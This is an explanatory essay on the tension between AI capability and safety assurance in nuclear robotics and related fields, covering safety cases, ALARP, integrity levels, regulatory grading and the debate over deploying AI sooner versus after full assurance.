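# AI capability and operational assurance in safety-critical robotics and AI development

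## What must be shown before AI is used where failure is dangerous

Engineers can program a robot arm in a nuclear waste plant to follow one fixed path, lifting a drum of known size from a known spot and lowering it onto a conveyor. Or they can fit the arm with cameras and software trained on thousands of examples, so that it can choose what to pick up from a heap of unknown waste, such as cut pipe, gloves, a crushed tin and a coil of hose, and where to grip it. An arm that chooses its own grasps is far more useful, since old nuclear sites hold plenty of waste that nobody recorded properly. It is also far harder to vouch for, because engineers can check every centimetre of a fixed path before the plant opens but cannot test the arm on every heap it might face.

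*Capability* is what a system can do, and over how wide a range of conditions. *Operational assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will stay acceptably safe throughout its use. More capable systems are usually harder to assure. This matters most where failure can kill people, contaminate land or spread beyond the place where it began, as with nuclear plants, aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

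People who agree about the tension still disagree about what to do. Some want to use such systems sooner, because waiting leaves people doing dangerous work by hand. Others want the full evidence first. A third group would put the AI inside a conventional system that limits what it can do, and assure that system instead. Which position is right depends a good deal on what counts as showing that something is safe, and engineers had worked out most of that long before robots used neural networks.

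### The safety case

British law puts the burden of proof on the operator, meaning the organisation legally responsible for a hazardous site or service. The person at the controls is called a supervisor. A nuclear operator meets that burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the arm will not break open a container of waste". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test records, calculations, inspection reports or years of operating history. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the part people are most tempted to skip. Test reports without an argument are not a safety case, because nobody has explained why those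 tests, rather than others, are enough to establish the claim.

The makers of the fixed-path arm might split the top claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. A steel stop and a measured drawing support the claim that the arm cannot reach the container store. A motor calculation and some crush tests support the claim that its grip cannot press hard enough to pierce a drum. Repeated power cuts on a test rig support the claim that its brakes hold the load if the power fails. The argument also depends on the claim that the arm has no other way of breaking a container. Engineers support this claim with hazard analysis, a methodical search for everything that could go wrong, and a reviewer may well question it closely. Most of the evidence concerns what the arm cannot do, which is relatively easy to prove.

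Software is harder to assure than hardware that wears out or breaks at a measurable load. A software fault is a mistake made during development, and it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. According to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the London safety consultancy Adelard for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator, the justification of a computer-based system in a British nuclear plant has two parts. The first is "production excellence", in which the developers show that they worked to a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. The second is a set of independent confidence-building measures, in which separate assessors examine and test the finished product. Both parts work best when people can read the design.

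### How safe is safe enough

"Acceptably" can be judged by more than one standard. The British standard is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the operator to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The word "grossly" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment on the death of a miner, and it means the operator must still adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit. ALARP also operates below an upper limit on risk. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, generally treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefit.

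Another standard is that a new system must be at least as good as what it replaces. French railway engineers have long applied a rule of this kind to new lines and signalling, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Then there are numerical failure targets. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that comes into play only now and then, such as an emergency stop, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed:

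| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Functions that work continuously have a separate scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour. A software team reaches a level such as SIL 3 largely by following the methods of specification, design, review and testing that the standard prescribes for that level. These methods get stricter as the level rises.

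The same machine can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose workers now sort the heap by hand, through gloves set in the wall of a sealed box, and occasionally puncture one. A robot arm that injures fewer people passes the comparison with current practice. It still fails ALARP if a cheap force limiter would remove half of the remaining risk and the operator has not fitted one. If the safety case relies on that limiter at SIL 2, the limiter must fail less than once in 100 demands, regardless of how dangerous the gloves were.

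These standards also require different evidence. A comparison requires a reliable accident figure for hand-sorting, which the plant may not have. ALARP requires a list of the alternatives and their costs. A numerical target requires either a very large number of trials or a development process that people have reason to trust. Of these, AI weakens trust in the development process the most.

### Why learned components upset the usual argument

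A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In the sorting arm, it is the software that turns a camera image into a grasp. Adelard describes a series of difficulties, each of which rules out a way around the previous one.

Conventional assurance compares what a program does with a complete statement of what it should do, and no such statement exists for grasping. "Pick up the object without dropping or crushing it" does not specify the right grip for a kinked hose lying half under a pipe. Adelard adds that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably program it directly, without AI. In practice, the training examples serve as the specification, including their gaps and accidental features. Because a failure is a departure from the specification, nobody can list all the possible failures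 either, which weakens the hazard analysis that the rest of the assurance case depends on.

Reviewers can do little to make up for a vague specification by reading the design of a trained neural network. In a conventional program, they can trace a requirement such as "never grip harder than 50 newtons" through the design to particular lines of code and the tests of those lines. A neural network's behaviour depends on a mass of numbers adjusted during training, and reviewers cannot identify a group of them that implements the 50-newton rule. Production excellence therefore loses much of its value as evidence. Good development practice normally counts as evidence because each stage catches mistakes from the stage before, but reviewers can catch few mistakes in a network when there is so little they can read. Analysis of the surrounding code can still prove the absence of certain run-time errors,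 but it cannot establish whether the grip is right.

That leaves testing the finished component from outside. Testing rests on an assumption that engineers seldom need to spell out: a system that behaves well at two nearby points behaves well between them. A spring-loaded valve that stays shut at 8 bar and at 9 bar will stay shut at 8.5. Adelard describes the output of an AI model as often a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", with edge cases in unexpected places. Two pictures of the same tin, a shade apart in brightness, might lead to a sound grasp and a dangerous one. A passed test then shows little beyond itself, and the number of possible images is far too large for anyone to try them all. (Random sampling can still put a limit on the average failure rate, though the number of trials climbs steeply as the target gets stricter.)

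Suppose the tests show that the arm mishandles drum lids. In a conventional program, someone corrects the faulty lines, tests the correction and reruns the older tests as a precaution. With a learned component, the team adds pictures of lids and retrains the model, which changes numbers that also affect how the arm handles hoses and gloves. The arm gets better at lids but may get worse at something unrelated. Adelard judges that nobody can predict these side effects for any but the simplest models, that each change therefore requires repeating all the tests, and that eliminating every error is "effectively impossible".

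World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the nuclear regulators of the UK, the US and Canada, who list among AI's possible benefits that it could improve rapidly by retraining on new information and experience. The consultancy Adelard sees this capacity for change as a reason to keep learning switched off in service. The safety case for a system that keeps learning would have to show that every change it could undergo is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. An operator can therefore improve the system only in steps, with new evidence at each step.

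Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. Its reasons support a slightly weaker conclusion, that nobody has a good way to *demonstrate* such reliability. A grasping model might in fact fail only once in 100,000 picks, but its owners would struggle to prove it without an enormous number of trials in conditions that match real use. Adelard's conclusion is an engineering judgement about methods of proof, not a measured failure rate.

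Adelard does not treat the conclusion as a ban either. Under ALARP, an operator might still justify AI that removes more risk than it adds, provided that the remaining risk is tolerable and the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. That case is easier to make for a robotic arm that takes people away from radiation. Much of the disagreement among the three camps is about how far such a benefit can compensate for missing evidence about the component.

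### Why flexibility costs confidence

A safety case holds only within an operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system should work. The term in standards for automated vehicles is "operational design domain". For the fixed-path arm, the domain is one drum, one spot and one conveyor. For the sorting arm, it has to cover shapes, weights, surfaces, lighting and the ways objects lie on top of one another.

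A more flexible system operates in a wider domain, and the evidence has to cover all of it. If six features of a scene can each take ten values, there are a million combinations, and two more such features raise the total to a hundred million. A test programme that covered the narrow domain well will cover the wide one thinly. Thin coverage is much weaker evidence for a learned component than for a valve, because engineers cannot safely infer how the learned component will behave between the tested points.

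The type of claim changes as well. The operator of the fixed arm can point to a steel stop and a weak motor. Once the arm is free to reach anywhere in the cell and to grip as hard as the job needs, those claims are gone, and the case has to rest on what the arm *will* do, which is just what a learned component makes hard to show. (Much of the appeal of confining AI lies in getting some of the "cannot" claims back.)

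Even the boundary of the domain is unclear. People define it in human terms, perhaps "metal objects under five kilograms, in normal indoor light". A learned component is dependable, at best, on input that resembles its training data, which may not match the written domain. Unfamiliar input, which engineers call out-of-distribution, can therefore occur well inside that domain, and the component may still return a grasp without any sign that it is a guess. Adelard identifies failures in other components that interact with the AI as a particularly difficult source of such input. A smeared lens or failing sensor produces images that the training data may barely represent, so the learned component is least predictable when something else has already gone wrong.

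A more capable model can be safer in an unchanged domain, where it may well drop fewer objects. Confidence in its safety falls when the operator uses it for a wider range of work, which is normally the reason for wanting a better model.

### Grading uses by autonomy and consequence

A tool that can shut down a reactor should require stronger proof than one that searches old manuals. In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a joint paper setting out high-level principles for keeping nuclear facilities safe and secure when AI is introduced (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). The regulators state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, one of its topics is how to manage a system based on the consequences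 of an AI failure and how autonomously the AI acts.

Crossing those two scales gives a grid of four boxes. The example uses below are illustrations, one to a box:

| | Failure has small consequences for safety | Failure has large consequences for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Little autonomy** | An assistant that finds regulations and old maintenance records for staff | A program that advises control-room staff on how to recover from a fault |
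| **Much autonomy** | An inspection robot that plans its own route through an empty, clean hall | An arm that chooses its own grasps in a heap of unknown radioactive waste |

The placements depend on the setting. If the inspection robot travels down a corridor lined with safety equipment, its placement moves to the right. If a person must approve each grasp before the arm moves, the arm's placement moves up, although that person might not spot a bad grasp.

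Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also written for ONR, builds on the regulators' grid with finer divisions, including four autonomy levels. Informative systems supply facts and advisory systems recommend a course of action. Neither acts, and Adelard rates the relative risk of both as low. It rates the relative risk of systems with limited control as medium and that of fully autonomous systems as high. Adelard advises ONR to develop and try out assurance methods for systems up to limited control before tackling full autonomy.

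In the route map, the consequence rating also depends on whether anyone would notice the failure, which the four boxes leave out. If an AI system's failure has a minor effect on safety functions, the rating is low when conventional monitors or an attentive person would catch the failure, and medium when the output would be plausible but wrong. For a significant effect, the ratings are medium and high respectively. This seems an improvement on a plain grid. It also shows why the "little autonomy" row is less reassuring than it sounds. Adelard warns that an informative or advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled staff about a critical decision, and fluent, wrong advice is among the hardest failures to notice.

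The ratings do not estimate how often failures happen, although risk ordinarily combines severity with likelihood. Adelard leaves likelihood out on purpose because it may be very hard to estimate for a learned component, above all for unfamiliar input, and may shift with each round of retraining. According to the route map, using AI may not be feasible at all in some safety-critical applications.

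### Where nuclear plants use AI in late 2026

Nearly all of the AI now used in American nuclear plants belongs in the top row of the grid, most of it on the left. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article reporting that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted it. The AI they adopted largely helps with documents. A plant has to record how it responds to every problem, even a crack in the pavement, and show regulators that it complies with many rules. Nuclearn, a start-up that sells language models for this work, told IEEE Spectrum that it had more than 65 US partners.

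The change has been quick. In April 2025, The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) described a tool at the Diablo Canyon plant in California that helped workers navigate millions of pages of regulatory documents. The plant's owner called it the first generative AI installed on site at a US nuclear power plant. Sixteen months later, the tool's supplier, Atomic Canyon (2026), announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American fleet after a six-month pilot. NIVA answers questions in plain language and cites the records it drew on, which the reader can check. It also searches operating experience, the industry's shared record of past problems. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the company's founder said the aim was to help workers do more, not replace them. Burkett's *AI at work* (2025)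 described AI tools that employees of Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors in the American South, had built for themselves. The tools had thousands of documented uses, including maintenance.

Some uses come closer to the reactor. According to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*, the US firm Blue Wave AI Labs forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, and in 2025 it shared an International Atomic Energy Agency award for this work with two plant operators. Atomic Canyon is developing another part of NIVA that will guide staff through troubleshooting, with a pilot planned for late 2026. Both uses remain advisory, but a wrong answer about a fault could matter much more than a mistake on a form.

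The Nuclearn and NIVA models do not perform safety functions, the ones that shut a reactor down or keep it cool. IEEE Spectrum notes that these models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". In the UK, Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still in the early stages of the first phase of its route map. Regulators are mostly running exercises. An OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project began with AI for real-time plant monitoring, and Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants worked from an invented use case and mock safety material. In the UK's regulatory sandbox of 2025–26, regulators and companies likewise work through a proposed use together, but the trial does not grant permission for it.

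Nuclear developers and researchers have begun using AI to prepare safety documents. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with documents such as NRC permits. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told the newspaper that his team drafts regulatory and safety documents with AI, which can get the work "between 70 and 90% of the way there". The expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it. On the grid, this is a document tool with little autonomy. But the documents are part of the evidence that a reactor is safe, so an error the expert missed would become part of the safety case.

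## The case for deploying sooner

Workers at old nuclear sites receive a radiation dose every year from jobs that robots could do. People who want to use AI sooner count that dose as a harm caused by waiting, along with road deaths and other harms that continue while engineers gather evidence. On this view, a regulator's decision to withhold permission also harms people, even though those people won't be named in accident reports. They argue too that machines improve through use, because real work reveals faults that a test rig misses. A long wait therefore prolongs the present harm and also delays the machine from becoming really good.

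Much of the argument comes from road safety. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator, who told a symposium in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. "If we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time," he said, and asked how many lives might be lost during the wait.

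### An estimate from driverless cars

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research institute, compares two kinds of policy for automated cars. One allows them on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the other holds them back until they are 75% or 90% safer.

In outline, the number of deaths in a year depends on how many miles people travel, what share of those miles automated cars cover, and how many deaths each kind of driver causes per mile:

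deaths = miles × [(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *a*]

Here *s* is the automated share, *h* is the human death rate and *a* is the automated death rate. With early release, *s* starts to grow sooner, and *a* starts to fall sooner as developers learn from cars in daily use. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, point out that the effects may be much greater in the long term than in the short term, so a policy based only on first-day safety may ignore most of them.

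Nobody knows how quickly people would buy the cars or how quickly the cars would improve, so Kalra and Groves ran the comparison across 500 scenarios with different assumptions about introduction, adoption and improvement, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy could prevent thousands more deaths than waiting over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. The policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every combination of conditions the researchers explored in the long term.

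Early release could save several hundred thousand lives only if the cars improve a great deal afterward. If every mile on American roads switched overnight to cars that were 10% safer and never got any better, they would save 3,520 lives a year, or about 106,000 over 30 years. This takes Rosekind's 35,200 deaths a year as the baseline and assumes no growth in traffic. Real adoption would be far slower, so the saving would be much smaller. If developers could improve the cars just as fast on test tracks, early release would still help, because more people would own the cars by the time they became good, but it would help much less.

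Early release wins in all the scenarios if the model's assumptions hold, but this result doesn't show how likely they are to hold. For example, a horrible crash in the first year might turn the public against the technology and slow adoption for a decade. Fraade-Blanar argues in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe* that the public will trust automated cars only if they are at least as safe as people expect ordinary cars to be.

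Someone also has to establish that the cars are 10% safer before they go on sale. In 2017, *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*, by Fraade-Blanar and Kalra, described the data as "still highly limited", both in miles driven and in how far the findings would apply to other systems and roads. Researchers can now compare real crash records with those of human drivers, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger do in *Rise of the machines* (2026). But a policy of releasing cars once they are 10% safer requires measurements precise enough to distinguish that improvement from a 10% decline in safety.

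### The British complaint about caution

An inspector who approves a robot that later drops a drum of waste can expect an inquiry, but if the inspector asks for another year of tests, nobody will hold an inquiry into the radiation dose workers receive that year. John Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on civil and defence nuclear regulation, told the Prime Minister in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) that British nuclear regulation "punishes failure but cannot reward success". He blamed operators and ministers as well as regulators.

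He found that operators often add a safety measure they consider unnecessary because complying costs them less than arguing. One told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator said nobody had asked. A reactor designer added expensive filters to its ventilation system for a benefit equal to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

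Fingleton's examples include a backup safety system at Hinkley Point C that uses no computers. The French reactor on which the plant is modelled has two separate control and protection systems, and British expectations led the developers to add this third one. It took over a decade to design, needed 76 more equipment cabinets in each of the two reactor units, and added hundreds of millions to the cost of the project. Fingleton presents the extra work and expense as a consequence of differing national requirements. An engineer who distrusts software might well think the third system brought some safety benefit, since a backup without computers cannot share a programming fault with the systems it backs up.

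Fingleton calls the nuclear sector slow to adopt AI and autonomous robotics, and in some cases "actively resistant". In Recommendation 41 of his review, he proposes a programme, funded jointly by government and industry, to speed up the use of digital technology, including AI, "as tools for experts". Its uses would include finding hazards, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and remote inspection by robots. He also praises the regulatory sandbox on robotics and AI, which helped develop a computer-vision system for hazardous work at Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear waste site. He says the system could save more than £100 million.

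Fingleton argues that the whole system demands too much evidence about small risks. None of this means that a learned component needs less evidence than other equipment. Whether the system demands too much evidence for filters tells us little about whether it does for a neural network that grips waste.

He does, however, want to replace ALARP's legal test of gross disproportion with one that asks only whether a precaution is proportionate to the risk. People would weigh several factors, including whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. An operator could then cite the dose a robot would have saved as a reason not to do another round of tests.

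Ministers accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), they repeated the phrase "Delay has a cost" several times and promised to carry out the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. They will let ONR take account of economic growth, climate and national security, which addresses Fingleton's point that regulators cannot give credit for success. They went less far on gross disproportion, promising to define the term in legislation, and they left the legal dose limits unchanged. For AI, they promised the digital programme, a network of universities to apply digital methods to nuclear safety, and training for students and working engineers. They call the package "smarter regulation" and deny that it is deregulation.

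### The American version

President Trump made a harsher version of the complaint in the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), issued in May. He accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for how such caution harms the country, and noted that other ways of making electricity carry risks too, such as air pollution. The order gives the NRC 18 months to make a final decision on any application to build and run a new reactor, and a year on any application to keep an old one running. It also makes the use of "emerging technologies" to speed up the modelling, testing and approval of reactor designs federal policy, but does not mention using AI to run a plant.

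Rian Bahran, a US Department of Energy official, went further at the International Atomic Energy Agency's first symposium on AI and nuclear energy, held in Vienna in December 2025. According to the French engineering publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur, he said that AI could double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. He called for faster validation of new nuclear plants and thought that AI could reduce the human share of running one to 5%. The article is openly hostile to this vision, objecting that it contradicts the agency's safety rules and that AI makes regulation more necessary. Bahran's 5% is also far from present practice, since American plants use AI mostly for paperwork.

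The NRC has since changed many of its procedures. In November 2026 it issued a final rule with strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. It has resisted the White House on one important point, the *linear no-threshold model*, which the order told it to reconsider. Under this model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose and no dose is entirely safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that in July the NRC proposed to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but to keep the linear model, because the evidence does not support a safe threshold.

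Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) proposed changes for saving the industry only $9.53 million a year. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, objected in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that workers and the public would receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, replied that the proposal made the rules clearer without lowering safety standards.

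### What three years of delay might cost

A hypothetical example shows how to weigh a delay. Ten workers sort waste by hand, and each receives 2 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year from this work. For comparison, Fingleton gives the average British exposure from all sources as about 2.7 mSv a year. The workers' combined dose is 20 person-millisieverts a year, and a robot arm would remove 80% of that, or 16 person-millisieverts. If the operator spends three more years on the safety case, the workers receive 48 person-millisieverts that the arm would have prevented.

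On the linear model, each extra millisievert raises a person's chance of a fatal cancer by about 0.005%. The delay therefore causes 0.0024 expected deaths, or about 1 chance in 420 of a single death. That is a small harm for one sorting cell. Across a thousand such jobs it comes to two or three deaths, which is why the argument has more force as a complaint about a whole industry's habits than about one robot. (Fingleton notes that the International Commission on Radiological Protection cautions against converting many tiny doses into a number of deaths, because the model is so uncertain at that end of the scale.)

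The arm might also cause accidents that hand-sorting would not. Its yearly benefit disappears once the added chance of an accident, multiplied by the total dose from that accident, reaches 16 person-millisieverts:

| Total dose from one accident (person-millisieverts) | Added yearly chance that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 160 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,600 | 1 in 100 |
| 16,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 160,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

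A spill that stays inside a sealed cell might belong in the top row, and a fire that carries contamination out of the building might belong near the bottom. An operator can rule out a 1-in-10 chance far more easily than a 1-in-10,000 chance, and at about 1 in 10,000 nobody has a good way to vouch for a learned component. The table also favors the arm in one respect, because it treats a dose spread over thousands of people as equal to the same total in one body, although a single very large dose can kill within weeks.

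A delay can also have benefits. If the arm runs for 20 years after the three years of work, that work must lower the expected accident dose by more than 2.4 person-millisieverts a year to outweigh the 48 person-millisieverts from the delay. More tests that find faults could easily achieve this, but rewriting the same documents for another committee would not.

American supporters of faster deployment have an extra problem with this calculation. Reason cites researchers at Idaho National Laboratory who concluded that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people receive the dose slowly. If such doses are harmless, the three-year delay has caused the ten workers no radiation harm, and there is no radiation argument for the robot. Anyone who rejects the linear model needs other reasons for speed, such as punctured gloves, cheaper electricity or less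 smoke from coal and gas. The British government still uses the linear model, so it can consistently count the workers' dose as a harm.

### Early failures have to be small ones

Most fatal road crashes kill one or two people, so a bad first year for driverless cars would add to a toll that the country already suffers. But the comparison with human drivers slightly understates the risk, because people make mistakes separately, while one faulty software update could put the same mistake into thousands of cars on the same day. In a nuclear plant, a single accident can outweigh the radiation dose avoided over many years, as the bottom row of the table shows, and an average over the years without an accident would not reveal that risk.

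People who favour early use can reply that operators should pick jobs where the worst accident is small. A robot could start in an empty hall, then move to a sealed cell with a few kilograms of waste in it, and only later go near anything that might burn or spread. Fingleton makes a related point when he objects to operators applying nuclear standards to ordinary hazards, such as lifting equipment, that cannot affect nuclear safety. Starting with such jobs is a good reply, but the operator then has to show that the worst accident really is small. The evidence for that comes from walls, locks and limits on how much waste is in the cell, and hardly at all from the AI's own record. At that point, people who favour early use and people who would confine AI agree about most of what to build.

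### Learning from use

Driverless cars gather a lot of experience because they drive in traffic all day and a fleet can share what one car encounters. A robotic arm sorting nuclear waste might be one of three in the country, working on a heap unlike any other. It may meet a dangerous situation only once in several years, so its developers have very little to learn from. Using that experience to improve the arm is also slow. If Adelard is right that engineers must repeat all the tests after each retraining, a learned component in a plant will improve only occasionally, and never as fast as the cars in RAND's more hopeful scenarios.

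People also have to report what goes wrong, and Fingleton warns that a push for speed can prevent this. When leaders stress schedules and costs without putting safety first, he writes, employees may favour quick delivery over understanding the hazard. He adds that a culture that punishes dissent keeps early warnings from surfacing until they are expensive to act on. A company that has promised savings from a robot is unlikely to welcome reports of the robot's near misses.

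Defenders of early use argue that developers cannot get realistic data any other way. Nobody can build a test heap that contains everything people threw into a silo in the 1960s, and a robot kept out of the silo until its evidence is complete may never enter it. The argument is strongest when people closely supervise a first use and learn from it before allowing wider use. The NRC has adopted something like this for reactors. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes guidance, in force since 23 November, that lets applicants draw on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

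Early use shifts some of the checking from before release to after it, so it needs outsiders who can closely examine a system already in service. American policy seems to be moving in the wrong direction on this. Also in November, the NRC issued a rule that narrows the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of independent experts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the panel will no longer receive every application to renew a reactor's licence, and its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research will end. The NRC puts the savings at roughly $390,000 a year. Nieh says the change will concentrate the panel's expertise on new and important safety questions, which would presumably include a plant controlled by AI. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.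 In Britain, *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), by the barristers of 39 Essex Chambers, raises a similar worry that the reforms might weaken regulatory independence.

### Who takes the risk and who gains

RAND's model adds up deaths across the whole country and counts every life equally, but deploying sooner may change who dies. A pedestrian killed by an early driverless car never agreed to the trial and might have been safe among human drivers. With the sorting arm, the workers gain most in health and the operator gains money, while the plant's neighbours gain very little and share the risk of the worst accident. Lyman similarly objects that the NRC's proposal would have the public take a risk for the industry's benefit.

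Legal limits give individuals some protection. In Britain, a worker may receive no more than 20 mSv of radiation a year and a member of the public no more than 1 mSv, however much good the activity does in total. But these limits only govern planned doses. A regulator must still decide how large a chance of a serious accident it may ask the neighbours to accept so that ten workers can leave the sorting cell.

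Supporters of earlier deployment reply that the present arrangement is also unfair. Workers who sort waste by hand bear a risk for everybody who used the electricity, and postponing the robot keeps them in that role. Delay can also move risk to people the decision-maker never considers. Fingleton gives the example of a dockyard where late safety improvements could affect the safety of operations at sea. Each operator has a legal duty to reduce only the risks it controls, and nobody has a duty to reduce the total. He wants one body for defence and another for decommissioning to weigh those risks together. The same people would then consider both the workers' yearly dose and the neighbours' small chance of a disaster, although they would still have to decide how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

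## The case for full assurance before use

The neighbours of a nuclear plant share the risks of its robots but usually cannot inspect them. Advocates of full assurance before use therefore want the operator to show that any hazard it introduces is under control, and the regulator to refuse permission until it does. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf defend this position against the push to license reactors faster. Their work comes from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large AI companies. They quote a British regulatory principle that operators must demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" on their sites.

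Full assurance still allows for some risk. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that some will remain once an operator has reduced it to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but they object to going ahead before anyone has properly worked out how large the risk is.

The operator is also better placed to carry the burden of proof, because it has the drawings, the test records and the engineers. If the regulator had to prove that a robot was dangerous, an operator that tested less would get permission more easily, because it would hold less evidence against itself.

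### When a doubt is enough

Supporters of this position also hold that missing evidence can justify a refusal even when nobody has found anything wrong. Take the hypothetical sorting arm again, which spares the workers 16 person-millisieverts of radiation a year. Suppose the worst accident would expose people to 160,000 person-millisieverts in total. The engineers are 99% confident that the arm adds almost no chance of such an accident, but they cannot rule out a hidden flaw that would cause one with a probability of 1 in 100 each year. The expected dose from that flaw is

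0.01 × 0.01 × 160,000 = 16 person-millisieverts a year

A 1% doubt therefore cancels the whole benefit. But if the worst accident stays inside a sealed cell and gives a total dose of 160 person-millisieverts, the same doubt adds an expected 0.016 person-millisieverts a year. That is a thousandth of the benefit, and it would be unreasonable to refuse the arm because of it.

The argument is stronger when a failure could cause irreversible harm. An office can withdraw a bad program and correct its output, but contaminated land may stay closed for decades, so even a first failure could do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

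The weakness of the burden-of-proof rule is that anyone can imagine a 1% chance of a hidden flaw in anything, and refusing permission is not always the safe choice. Waste in a decaying silo may leak while the regulator waits. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) lists faster removal of hazards from old sites among the possible benefits of AI. The rule works best where a plant can safely stay as it is while the evidence is gathered. Where it can't, the operator is responsible for the hazard of delay as well as the hazard of the robot, so a gap in the evidence about the robot is not enough reason on its own to refuse it.

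### A licence chapter in a day

Much of the recent argument has been about documents, because AI companies now offer to write the safety analyses on which a licence depends. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had worked with two national laboratories, Microsoft and the company Everstar to turn an existing safety analysis into part of a licence application for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The original was a preliminary analysis of a generic high-temperature gas reactor, in the form the department requires for demonstration reactors. Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, converted it into a 208-page document in the NRC's form in one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. The tool also identified missing or incomplete information that an NRC application would need.

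An expert then checked the document for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar, and the department praised its quality, rigour and depth. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the document was chapter 5 of an application and that the reviewer called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version.

That is a good result for a conversion. But people had already analysed the reactor's safety, so we can learn little from the exercise about whether AI can find a hazard that nobody has written down. The announcement also gives no count of the errors the expert found, and the department is still developing its system for scoring the tool's performance.

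The department adds that AI could cut both writing and review times by as much as 50%, citing a recent study by its National Reactor Innovation Center. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for the center's approach, but only as a potential saving. The paper is a plan for testing a Microsoft tool and contains no results.

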